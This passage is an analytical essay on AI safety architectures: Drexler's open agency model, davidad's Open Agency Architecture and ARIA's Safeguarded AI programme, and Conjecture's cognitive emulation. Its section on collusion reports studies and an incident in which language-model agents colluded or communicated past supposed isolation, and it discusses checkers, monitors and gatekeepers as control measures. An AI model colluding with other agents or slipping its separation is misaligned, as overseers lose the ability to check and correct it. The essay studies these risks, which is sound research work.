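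Agents that read the same question also have no new evidence to give each other, so debate can only improve their reasoning. Anthropic's subagents read different web pages, so they can contribute evidence the others lack. This probably explains some of the difference in results between research and exam questions. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) fits this pattern. With equal thinking tokens, single agents did better on questions that require several facts, and multi-agent systems became competitive when the single agent could no longer use its context well.

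All these tasks are much smaller than building a bridge. Planning an electricity system is closer to what Drexler had in mind, and *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares the two approaches on eight power systems using a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In the base-year tests, both approaches chose plans of identical cost for five systems, and the multi-agent plans cost slightly more for the other three (New York, Mexico and South Africa).

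### What a checker adds

Suppose a job has ten steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the model gets it right immediately, or if the checker catches the error and the retry is right:

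0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988.

The whole job now succeeds with probability 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%.

If checking a step costs as much as doing it, adding a checker roughly doubles the cost. For the same money, a single model could do the whole job twice, and at least one attempt would succeed with probability 1 − 0.4², or about 84%. Anyone who can reliably test the finished result could get most of the benefit that way. A checker at every step is more useful when no such test exists or when a mistake does damage before the job is finished, and both are true of a bridge.

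The gain shrinks if the checker is a second copy of the same model and shares some of its blind spots. It might, for example, catch 80% of ordinary errors but none that fall in a shared blind spot.

| Share of errors in the blind spot | Errors caught | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| 25% | 60% | 97.9% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 96.9% | 73% |
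| 75% | 20% | 96.0% | 66% |
| 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 60% |

These figures are still optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a retry is as likely to succeed as any other attempt. A model that has just failed at a step is probably more likely than usual to fail at it again.

Real checkers seem to remove well under 80% of errors. Kim and colleagues found that systems whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. If errors at each of the ten steps fell by that much, the job would succeed about 67% of the time, compared with 60% without a checker.

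Anthropic had a similar experience with its application builder. At first, the evaluator would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work anyway. The engineer who built it had to read the evaluator's logs, find judgements they disagreed with, and rewrite its instructions over several rounds. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The evaluator was useful once tuned. Asked in one sentence for a program that makes video games, a single agent produced one whose games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was a single comparison on one request, and the budgets weren't matched.

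When Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder ones. This pattern is worrying for Drexler's purposes. A company that uses critics only to catch ordinary mistakes will have less reason to pay for them as its models improve, even though a model that makes few mistakes could still propose a harmful plan.

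Using different models as critics might reduce the shared blind spots, as Drexler hoped. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But the scores measured task completion, and a weaker model could make a team less capable while still catching faults that the stronger one misses.

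### Did anyone measure safety?

Today's multi-agent systems are mostly not the prototype Drexler lacked. Anthropic graded its research system on accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and efficient use of tools. The studies in PACE's comparisons were about accuracy. Kim and colleagues do describe some of their results as safety bounds, reporting that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. But these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and none of their tasks tested whether a checker would stop a harmful plan.

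Yang and Shi (2026) came closer in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, which tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents have to follow a written policy and can change records in a database. Changing a record they shouldn't is a bit like carrying out a bad plan.

Yang and Shi's multi-agent system separated planning, acting and advice. A lead agent talked to the customer and made the plan, a database agent carried out its instructions, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. All three shared one token budget, which was based on the single agent's usage. Yang and Shi preregistered the study and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations.

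The single agent did better in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The multi-agent system's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. Without a budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Some of its other failures became cases where it ran out of budget or did nothing.

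This result counts against that particular system, but it is weak evidence against the open agency model. Yang and Shi acknowledge that the lead agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and that about three quarters of its orders to change records were not carried out exactly as written. They prepared a fix but did not rerun the full experiment.

The policy advisor also had no power to stop anything. It responded only when the lead agent consulted it, and the database agent carried out orders without a veto. Yang and Shi outlined, but did not test, a version with a checker that could veto orders and messages, which would have been much closer to Drexler's proposal. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that checkers that compared an agent's actions with the conversation raised airline scores by 6 to 12 points, though without matching the computing budget.

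### Do language models collude?

Since Drexler made his argument about collusion, researchers have studied collusion directly in language models, mostly under conditions he expected would make it easier.

*Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that work together on a shared task. When the researchers gave two ordinary agents a private channel, without prompting them to collude, the agents' actions and messages both differed on measures of collusion from those of a control group without one. This result supports Drexler's insistence on open communication between components. The experiments don't test critics whose job is to find fault with another agent's work.

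Competition between agents may not be enough to prevent collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents in two simulated games choose to use secret tools that give them an unfair advantage, with harmless tools as a control. Researchers could run the same test on an open agency, with a planner and a critic as the players.

Memory is the condition developers can most easily change. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes pairs of agents that each give a verdict in every round and learn to both accept when doing so is rewarded. For each of three models, the researchers collected 15 cases in which collusion had formed within ten rewarded rounds. They then either removed the reward or replaced one agent with a fresh copy and left its partner's memory intact.

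The replacement test is relevant to Drexler's plan to load a fresh copy of each critic for every job. If a partner that remembers the old arrangement can draw a newcomer into it, fresh critics are not enough and the planner needs a fresh memory too. Still, Drexler would have predicted collusion between two similar agents that meet repeatedly. Collusion among many different critics with opposing jobs and no memory or private channel would be much stronger evidence against him.

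METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated and acted together in the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is mainly evidence about careless separation. The agents had similar objectives because they were working on the same evaluation, and the barriers between them didn't hold. Drexler's full design also has opposing critics, human approval and monitors, but it still needs barriers that work. He treated communication between models as something developers could leave out, but they can rely on that only if they check that the models have no other way to communicate.

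## What did public funding produce from davidad's Open Agency Architecture?

davidad accepted Drexler's argument that developers could make collusion between AI systems very unlikely, provided they used many systems and designed the arrangement carefully. He was much less confident about a contest between just two, which he expected to end in collusion as the systems became more intelligent. His own Open Agency Architecture (OAA) relies mainly on formal checking rather than on AI critics. In 2024 a British public agency backed a version of this idea with £59m, before anyone had shown it working.

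### From a world model to a limited deployment

davidad wanted a system powerful enough to end what he called the acute risk period, roughly the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a catastrophe. Balancing an electricity grid is a much smaller job, but he later considered it as an early application, and the main steps are the same. The numbers in this example are invented.

A grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, and its operator wants an AI controller for a fleet of batteries that will keep the frequency above 49.5. When a power station fails, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

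50P / 2E hertz per second,

where P is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery, in gigawatt-seconds.

Engineers and AI assistants begin by writing a world model that includes this equation. They conclude that a single failure removes at most 1.2 gigawatts, that at most ten failures happen in a year, and that the batteries respond too late in at most one failure in 1,000. They can't say exactly how much energy the machinery will hold, because that depends on which power stations are running, but they expect between 150 and 250 gigawatt-seconds. davidad's world model is a set of possible worlds, and a proof has to hold for all of them, so no one has to guess a probability for each value in that range. He called this approach infra-Bayesian. He expected AI to do much of the writing, leaving people with work closer to reviewing code.

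The operator and other affected people then state their requirements in the model's terms. In this example, the chance that the frequency falls below 49.5 hertz during the year must be at most 1%. davidad also wanted AI services to look for outcomes that meet the stated requirements but people would hate. For instance, a controller could keep the frequency up by cutting off a town, so the operator adds a requirement to address that.

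Next, developers train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator that searches for ways the policy could go wrong. The resulting controller keeps 1.2 gigawatts of battery power in reserve and sells the rest. If the people involved want different things, another program proposes a compromise between candidate policies, and the people decide together whether to deploy it.

A checking program has to confirm the 1% limit before deployment. In the worst case the model allows, the frequency falls at 50 × 1.2 / 300 = 0.2 hertz per second. If the batteries make up the loss within two seconds, the frequency gets no lower than 49.6 hertz, so only a late response can break the requirement.

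An AI can prove the rest by supplying a certificate, a piece of evidence that is much easier to check than to find. One kind is a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 once the requirement is broken, and never rises on average. A standard theorem then guarantees that the chance of ever breaking the requirement is no more than the starting score. For this grid, the score can be 0.001 times the number of failures that could still happen this year. If that number is k, the next failure sends the score to 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise lowers it to 0.001(k − 1). The expected new score is

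0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001(k − 1) ≤ 0.001k.

The score starts the year at 0.01, which proves the limit. An AI might need weeks to find a certificate for a realistic grid, but a small, trusted program could check it quickly. davidad's plan depends on this difference. An untrustworthy AI could slow the search, but it could not make the checker accept a false proof.

The operator uses the controller for one year, then updates the model and repeats the process. Like Drexler, davidad thought a time limit would discourage a well-trained system from trying to entrench itself. He suggested a limit of some decades for the system he ultimately had in mind.

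### How a wrong world model defeats the proof

Suppose lightning disables a 1.2-gigawatt power station and also makes rooftop solar panels across the region disconnect, which removes another 0.6 gigawatts. With 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency now falls at 0.3 hertz per second and passes 49.5 hertz after about 1.7 seconds. The batteries have only 1.2 gigawatts in reserve, so they couldn't replace all the lost power even if they responded in time. The proof is still correct for the modelled grid, but the model doesn't include the possibility that the solar panels disconnect as well.

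Training can make such gaps more dangerous. A human operator might keep extra power in reserve out of caution, but the controller earns money by selling power, so it keeps only as much as the model requires. A more capable planner would find more savings of this kind, each of which would depend on the model being right. A commenter on davidad's post similarly argued that anything able to find a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

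If the modellers had allowed for larger failures, the check would have rejected this controller, and the operator would have had to pay for more and faster batteries. But if they allow for everything they can imagine, no controller will pass. The same commenter thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in finding sets of worlds wide enough to include reality but narrow enough to leave any useful policy. This was the step he wanted a toy example of.

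davidad planned for some AI modellers to search for events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. That would catch events the model wrongly includes. It would not catch the solar panels, because the model wrongly excludes them. Someone would have to notice them in grid data or know about them already.

By 2024, davidad's plans also included a monitor that compares incoming data with the model, and a backup policy that gives up some performance for stronger guarantees in more situations. In the grid example, the monitor detects that the frequency is falling faster than the model allows, and the backup disconnects some factories. This could work if it happens within 1.7 seconds. These additions improve the design, although the backup's guarantee also comes from a model.

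In 2022 davidad argued that if any of his main hypotheses was wrong, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This seems too optimistic about the world model, because the check that rejects a policy for not meeting its requirements wouldn't reveal an event missing from the model.

### Objections to the plan, and davidad's replies

davidad had once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's similar work on the grounds that no formal model can prove anything about the real world. He changed his mind because he came to think that people could make good enough models, probably only if they represented their uncertainty as ranges.

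People are also bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and a description of what humanity wants would be much longer. davidad pointed to Google, where he said at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. This shows that large groups can review a great deal of formal text. It is weaker evidence that they could check a model that has to be right before anyone uses it, since Google can fix a bug after release.

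A useful neural network may also be too large for anyone to understand. davidad replied that a checker works with the whole network, so people only need to understand the world model. Developers would discard any parts of the trained world model that nobody could understand. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for policies, because even for a simple game like Go, the best policy can be beyond human understanding. However, the discarded parts might include useful ones, such as those needed for the solar panels.

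davidad also expected Nate Soares to object, much as Ngo had to CAIS, that services strong enough to matter would include a dangerous general intelligence. He agreed that the planning component would contain something like a general intelligence, and he relied on the formal requirements to direct it. He conceded that OAA avoids rather than solves the problem of building an AI that humanity could trust indefinitely, and he saw OAA as a compromise for a world with little time and not enough theory.

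One reader doubted that the danger would be confined to planning, because an AI that builds a world model is already gaining understanding that people lack. davidad expected the world model to consist mostly of known science and the new ideas to come from engineering during planning, where the checker would apply. This is plausible for electricity grids, which engineers understand well, but less convincing for whatever would end the acute risk period.

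Another reader thought the plan was far too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than ours, and davidad agreed. In May 2023, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* proposed that volunteers begin building the system. Most of its projects involved agenda-setting and modelling, and it left model checking to others, so finishing them all would not have produced a prototype.

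### The plan for £59m

davidad became director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, and published the first version of the programme's thesis in February 2024. The revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), published under his full name, describes a "gatekeeper" built from the most capable AI models available. The gatekeeper would model a task, prove limits on another AI's behaviour and let that AI act only within them. The programme aimed for a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing, supply chains or clinical trials.

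He divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a particular doubt.

| Technical area | Planned result | Doubt it was meant to answer | Later history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolding (TA1) | A language and software for writing world models and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning (TA2) | A trained controller with proven safety limits that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Certified AI can't compete | Cancelled |
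| Applications (TA3) | An organisation using such a system in practice | Nobody would choose certified AI over ordinary AI | Moved to cybersecurity |

The machine-learning area would have come closest to a comparable demonstration. Dalrymple wanted the certified controller to perform better and be more resilient than uncertified controllers on an important, complex system. Teams in the applications area would have supplied the benchmarks. The comparison would still have needed a stated cost for each controller.

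A simulation can't reveal an event that its designers left out, so this test alone would not have caught the solar panels. The applications area was supposed to address such omissions by putting a system into real use. Together, the two areas could have tested OAA's central claim.

The revised thesis also accepted weaker evidence than a full proof. Researchers could use methods whose estimates are certain to approach the right answer eventually, if they also searched for worst cases. Suppose such a method runs for a week and estimates the chance of a grid failure at 0.8%. Nobody could yet be sure that the true figure was below 1%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by davidad and his co-authors that restated the general idea, had included both kinds of evidence.

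ARIA planned the applications work in two phases. In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £5.4m to about ten teams to study customers' needs, write models by hand and prepare test problems of increasing difficulty. The teams had to choose problems with an existing method to compare against. A second phase, worth a little over £8m, would then pay two to four teams to build working systems, which would have been the first results that could be compared with those methods. ARIA hoped an operator would be using one of the systems by 2028.

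### Why ARIA dropped the planned demonstrations

In April 2025, ARIA invited organisations to compete for the machine-learning work. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page (2025), up to five teams would get three and a half months to write full proposals, and one non-profit organisation would then receive £18m.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the final applications were due. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would select nobody, because models would soon have many of the abilities he wanted "by default". He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop. davidad said he hadn't thought of that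 option but quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

ARIA cancelled the second phase of the grid, transport and supply-chain applications a few months later. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme page again cites the speed of AI progress, but with a different argument. The applications were meant to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That would have been most useful if developers were still withholding AI with dangerous uses, but ARIA concluded that such AI was becoming openly available anyway. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few of them.

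davidad moved to an advisory role during this period, and Ammann replaced him as director. In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18m to tooling and made cybersecurity the initial focus for applications. She also gave another reason for the change, which was that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

In 2024 ARIA excluded verified software from its call for applications because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. By 2026 it had chosen security software for much the same reason. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but each proof took a great deal of skilled work. ARIA wanted to find out whether AI could reduce that work enough to make such proofs practical for widely used systems. It awarded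 £22m to eight projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

### What the funded teams produced

The theory work was the furthest along. ARIA lists 22 theory projects under *Safeguarded AI*, 15 active and 7 closed. Some study certificates like the danger score above. Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed the infra-Bayesian approach, led one of the closed projects. ARIA wanted the teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI would write models, requirements and proofs. This groundwork is necessary, but it can't show whether a certified controller performs well.

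Nine teams worked on the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project aimed to use PRISM, an existing verification program, to put numerical guarantees on AI that manages business processes. ARIA also funded a project at Conjecture.

ARIA gives more detail about the results of another project, SAILS, in which a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. HASH was then working with companies to build and test tools. These results are reasonable for a first phase, but the only measurement among them is the number of interviews, and they include no comparison between a certified system and the methods that drug companies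 already use.

### Money before a demonstration

ARIA committed £59m and recruited staff without having seen a prototype. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that nobody funds an architecture until its author can show it working. But ARIA exists to fund things that nobody has yet shown to be possible, so its decision is weak evidence of what an AI company would do.

davidad himself thought that the missing demonstration mattered a great deal. Dalrymple included a simple game-theory model of whether powerful countries and companies would agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. He assumed they currently believed that this approach needed 30 years of research and would meanwhile earn 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI. He hoped a successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, which in his model was enough to make agreement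 rational.

An alignment tax of 94% is tolerable only if everyone agrees to accept it. Once Ammann judged such an agreement less likely, a certified system had to be worth using even if competitors used uncertified ones. Verified security software can meet that standard, because a bank can benefit from a safer component even if other banks don't use it.

The pace of AI progress was a good reason not to spend £18m on a specialised organisation whose models might be out of date within a year. It was a weaker reason to give up comparing certified grid controllers with uncertified ones. AI companies may well train models that are excellent at writing proofs, but they have little reason to run that comparison. ARIA could have paid for a smaller test using ordinary commercial models. It cancelled the work before anyone had built a certified controller, so no test had shown one performing worse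 than a baseline.

The cybersecurity projects may still provide some of the missing evidence. A separate team will attack the verified software, and Ammann wants users to be able to compare the results with existing baselines. Success would show that AI can help prove useful properties of large systems, which is one requirement of davidad's plan. It would provide much less evidence about world models, because a program's code already describes precisely most of what the proof is about, while somebody would have to write such a description for an electricity grid.

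## What did Conjecture build for cognitive emulation?

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture and announced it in April 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier helped start EleutherAI, an open-source group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, and had built several large language models. Conjecture had raised about $10m from venture capitalists, much less money than davidad's programme had. In February 2023 the company made cognitive emulation (CoEm), a proposed alternative to scaled language models, its main safety project.

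### Human reasoning without a human brain

Conjecture wanted to build systems whose abilities people could predict and limit. It did not claim that these systems would share human values or be safe to leave unsupervised. For example, it wanted a program that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A strong human player recognises patterns, picks out a few promising moves and looks some way ahead. A program that worked like this could list each move it rejected and why.

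The word "emulation" can suggest the older idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls such copies "ems". Conjecture wanted to reproduce only the steps of a thought process, not the neurons. An em is as hard to read as a brain, so trusting one means trusting the original person and the copying process. Conjecture wanted people to trust a CoEm because they could understand the system itself.

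Conjecture expected that parts of the system would still work without anyone knowing how. It called this kind of computation "Magic". Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is a lot of human intuition. Developers usually give a system new abilities by adding more Magic, for instance by training a bigger network. Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible and to record where it was and why it was there. It compared this with Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe uses of memory by default. Programmers who need to break the rules must label that part of the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look for problems.

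Engineers have a better chance of predicting what a system can do before they release it if they understand most of it and know which parts they don't understand. Long after GPT-3's release, users were still discovering abilities and kinds of failure that nobody had predicted. Conjecture wanted to keep a CoEm's abilities within a human-like range because existing laws and institutions are built around that range. For example, a bank may unknowingly rely on the limits of human clerks to prevent fraud, since no clerk can write a million convincing letters in a day.

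Conjecture also proposed a test. A CoEm should be able to replace a person in any arrangement that includes people without breaking the arrangement or changing its behaviour much. Suppose an office has a clerk who prepares payments and a manager who signs them. A CoEm clerk should ask for missing receipts, make roughly the same mistakes as a human clerk, and stop when the manager says so. A system that rewrote the accounting software to work faster would fail the test, even if all its payments were correct.

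This test is good for one replacement but less useful for many. One reader pointed out that CoEms could run very fast and in many copies. A hundred copies working at 20 times human speed would do 2,000 person-years of work in a year. Each copy might pass the test while the group had abilities that no office has ever had. Copies also share blind spots, so a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool them all.

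Conjecture expected CoEms to be easy to direct towards new tasks. People can put enormous effort into fairly arbitrary goals, such as finishing a video game as fast as possible. Conjecture thought this flexibility would come naturally with human-like reasoning, and that developers could mostly leave out emotions and desires. Careful users could then use CoEms to work on harder safety problems, and perhaps end the acute risk period before anyone deployed AGI, though a careless or malicious user could still do great harm.

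Three readers who worked through the proposal together doubted that people are so easy to redirect. Paying a worker to do something else changes the worker's incentives, but usually not the worker's goals. They asked how anyone would change the goals of an equally intelligent and powerful neighbour. Another reader noted that developers can do things to a program that nobody can do to a neighbour, such as editing it, wiping its memory and running it through the same situation thousands of times. Developers do have these advantages, but they would have them with any software, including a language model, so they are not a reason to make the software think like a person.

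### What readers asked for

The proposal gave general principles but no worked example, and several readers asked what an experiment would look like. One guessed that Conjecture would take language models apart and explain them piece by piece until less Magic was left. The same reader worried about how far researchers still had to go. One paper's explanation of how language models learn from examples in a prompt was a clear match only for a single-layer network doing linear regression. Another reader thought that if anyone could set out to build human-like systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would remain. This reader considered the proposal more of a wish than a research agenda unless Conjecture had a secret method.

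The group of three also asked for examples of past systems that were both powerful and understandable. Conjecture had compared CoEm to Deep Blue, a discouraging example because AlphaZero was much stronger. Another reader recalled that researchers had tried to build AI from understood parts before deep learning, with much worse results. The best example is probably ordinary software such as databases and compilers, which are powerful at what they do and which engineers understand well enough to rely on. But nobody had written ordinary software that could summarise a contract or answer a vague question nearly as well as GPT-3.

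Wei Dai, who had earlier questioned CAIS, disputed the claim that people have plenty of experience building safe systems out of human-level parts. He pointed to corporations, which were racing one another to build AI, and noted that Conjecture itself had given this race as its reason for secrecy. Someone replied that food companies don't routinely and knowingly poison their food and that medicine does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. Wei Dai's objection is serious for anyone who expects existing laws to keep CoEms safe, but it is weaker against Conjecture's narrower claim that people can predict a human-like system better than an alien one.

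The group of three used the example of a child to explain why a system's future abilities are hard to predict. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old girl's brain, they could say what she was able to do now, but perhaps not what she would be able to do at 30. The same would be true of a CoEm that keeps learning. Conjecture could have released fixed versions, as Drexler suggested, although a fixed system can still gain abilities when users give it new tools.

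Readers also asked whether CoEm could compete with a single network trained end to end and, if not, whether the plan depended on governments banning such networks. One thought Conjecture should have started seven years earlier. Another replied that in the human genome project, a rival using different technology started about seven years late and finished at about the same time. That comparison supports Conjecture only if its method is faster, and Conjecture had called its own path slower.

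Another argument was that CoEm could be a sound design and still arrive too late for its main purpose. One sceptic expected AI to become very dangerous soon after it became very helpful for safety research. Some other system would probably become that helpful first, and Conjecture would then have to catch up before AI became very dangerous.

One commenter saw cognitive emulation's similarity to Drexler's open agency model and anticipated the problem with all these architectures. The commenter argued that having several components doesn't in itself make an AI readable, reliable or easy to redirect, and that somebody has to demonstrate those properties for a specific design. The commenter added that people are poor models for some of these properties, since they are hard to interpret and often impossible to persuade.

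Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) answered some of the questions. It conceded that CoEm systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, but said this was by design. The proposal offered users the ability to read how a system solved a problem, edit the steps and correct errors. Whether CoEm could compete therefore depended on whether customers would value those features enough to accept a less powerful system.

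In March 2023 Leahy also signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later that year he worked with ControlAI, a non-profit, to persuade governments to pause the development of AGI. This campaigning complemented the work on cognitive emulation, because a slower method is much more likely to succeed if governments hold back the faster one.

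### The cost of secrecy

Before publication, the CoEm announcement was reviewed under Conjecture's policy on information that might be dangerous to publish. The company's worry was reasonable, because if understanding a system makes it easier to improve, a detailed account of CoEm could have helped the companies that Conjecture was trying not to help.

That is a better reason to withhold a method than to withhold results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month, it published test scores but kept the model's size and training method secret. Conjecture could similarly have published, for instance, how often its engineers correctly predicted a system's failures. Competitors would have learned from a good result that the approach was worth copying, but some copying would have been welcome if CoEm was safer than what they were doing.

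Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to interpret the lack of results. One commenter discussing an outside critique of Conjecture said that only a few of the company's public posts had met the standard they expected. The commenter couldn't tell whether the information policy, ordinary start-up problems or the difficulty of the research was to blame, and a potential funder would have been in the same position.

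### A small program in place of a prompt

By July 2023 Conjecture was describing CoEm in more practical terms. It planned to build libraries of "macros", small routines that each do a task about as well as a person, and to use language models sparingly within them. When the libraries lacked a macro, a larger system would build one under human supervision. That system resembles Drexler's service for developing other services. Conjecture wanted to avoid autonomous agents and swarms of agents altogether.

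*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) calls such routines cognitive programs. A cognitive program is anything you could write on a sheet of paper, hand to an intern, and expect the intern to do reasonably well.

Checking expenses is one such job, and an invented example shows how a cognitive program differs from a single prompt. A company refunds staff who take customers to dinner, up to £30 for each person at the table. Anything over £100 needs a manager's approval. An employee claims £96 for a dinner for three, so the correct refund is £90.

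The company gives a language model the rules, the claim form and the receipt in a single prompt, and asks how much to pay. The model answers £96. An auditor can ask it why, but its explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer.

A cognitive program divides the job into steps:

| Step | Who does it | Result for this claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the total and the number of diners | Language model | £96, 8 diners |
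| Decide whether this was a business dinner | Language model | Yes |
| Multiply the number of diners by £30 | Ordinary code | £240 |
| Take the smaller of the total and the limit | Ordinary code | £96 |
| Pay up to £100, or ask a manager | Ordinary code | Paid |

The program pays the wrong amount too, because the model has misread a badly printed 3 as an 8. But the auditor can find the mistake in the first row, and the company can add a line of code that compares the number of diners with the names on the claim form and sends any mismatch to a person. The company also knows that all the Magic is in the first two steps, and that neither can authorise a payment of more than £100. It could also put a £100 limit around the single prompt.

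Dividing the job also lets the company test each step on old claims. Suppose the model misreads 2% of receipts and misjudges 5% of dinners, and either mistake spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the program gets

0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

of claims right. If the new check catches three quarters of the misreadings, and a person corrects them, the figure rises to 0.995 × 0.95, or about 94.5%. The single prompt might score 90% or 97%, and the only way to find out is to run both on the same claims. What the company has gained is the knowledge that nearly all the remaining errors come from judging whether a dinner was business.

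It could divide that step further by asking whether the guest works for a customer and whether a meeting was in the calendar. Each division moves some judgement out of the language model and into rules that people can read. Sooner or later the company will reach a question that nobody knows how to turn into rules, such as whether a friendly note from the employee is a plausible excuse for a missing receipt. Ngo had the same trouble with CAIS when he tried to divide up essay writing. Little Magic may remain in many routine office jobs, but it could be most of the work in the research Conjecture wanted CoEms to do.

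### Tactics and its programming language

Conjecture's main public tool was Tactics, an online platform for writing and running programs of this kind. A single line of code could send a request to a language model and store the answer. Leahy and Alfour's sample line asked for a random fluffy mammal. Other software could call the finished program over the internet. The platform handled databases, logins and extra capacity, and users could switch between companies' models.

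This software is rather ordinary for a project meant to end the acute risk period. Leahy and Alfour explained that their researchers had lost more time to getting software running than to a shortage of research ideas. Whenever the researchers tried to turn an experiment into something useful, such as a writing assistant or an internal search engine, they got stuck on the same chores.

Conjecture also designed a programming language called CTAC (Cognitive Tactics). Conjecture took the idea from Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs and has its own language for the tactics used to find them. In that language, a single keyword tries a tactic and restores the whole proof if the tactic fails. Doing this in most programming languages takes a lot of awkward code, because the programmer has to track everything that might need restoring.

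Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for controlling language models. One would check the record of a program's recent steps and, if something seemed wrong, pause the program until a person had reviewed it. The expenses program, for example, could pause after reading "8 diners" on four receipts in a row. Other possible commands would have a program write notes on its recent steps or turn a record of them into a new routine. They called CTAC "an early proof of concept" and said it was far from complete.

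Tactics partly answered the reader's complaint that nobody else could use CoEm, since any developer could call a Tactics program from existing software. But Tactics relied on existing language models, so Conjecture's first public tool made it easier to use the large black boxes that CoEm was proposed as an alternative to. Conjecture could keep track of where the Magic was, as it had promised, but each call to a model still involved an enormous amount of it.

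### The roadmap of December 2024

Leahy and Alfour planned five phases, each building on the one before, though they expected the work to overlap.

| Phase | Purpose | State in December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Infrastructure | Make AI programs easy to write and run | Tactics was open for anyone to try |
| 2. Language | Give programmers better control over models | CTAC was available in an early form |
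| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many routines without losing track of them | Some debugging tools existed inside the company |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model new things and know what it has learned | Research on further training of existing models |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that solve hard problems as people do | Some internal work |

Leahy and Alfour supported the plan with a story about Oracle's database. According to a former employee, the code is so tangled that changing one line means running millions of tests, which takes days. They thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one piece of the code alone. AI developers can test a language model only from the outside, and fixing one failure often causes another elsewhere.

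They also argued that engineers usually can't build much beyond what they understand, because a program that nobody understands eventually becomes too hard to extend. AI developers have escaped this limit because they can make a system more capable by adding data and computing power, without better understanding how it works. This explains well why scaling worries people. It also explains why Conjecture, which intended to wait for that understanding, was likely to fall behind competitors that didn't.

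The third phase was inspired by Voyager, a system that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. GPT-4 writes small programs, such as one that makes a chest, rather than controlling the game directly. Later programs can use earlier ones, so the system gains new skills while GPT-4 stays the same, and people can read everything it has learned. Leahy and Alfour wanted to use this approach for ordinary computer work and let people review a program before it runs, interrupt it while it runs, and study the record afterwards.

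They noticed that Voyager's library got worse as it grew. After some sensible early skills, it acquired a separate program for safely catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. This problem is more serious for CoEm than for Minecraft, because Conjecture's safety claim was about the abilities of the whole system, and someone who can read each of 10,000 routines may still not know what they can do in combination. Leahy and Alfour recognized the problem and proposed to address it with measures of complexity, stricter programming languages and better debugging tools.

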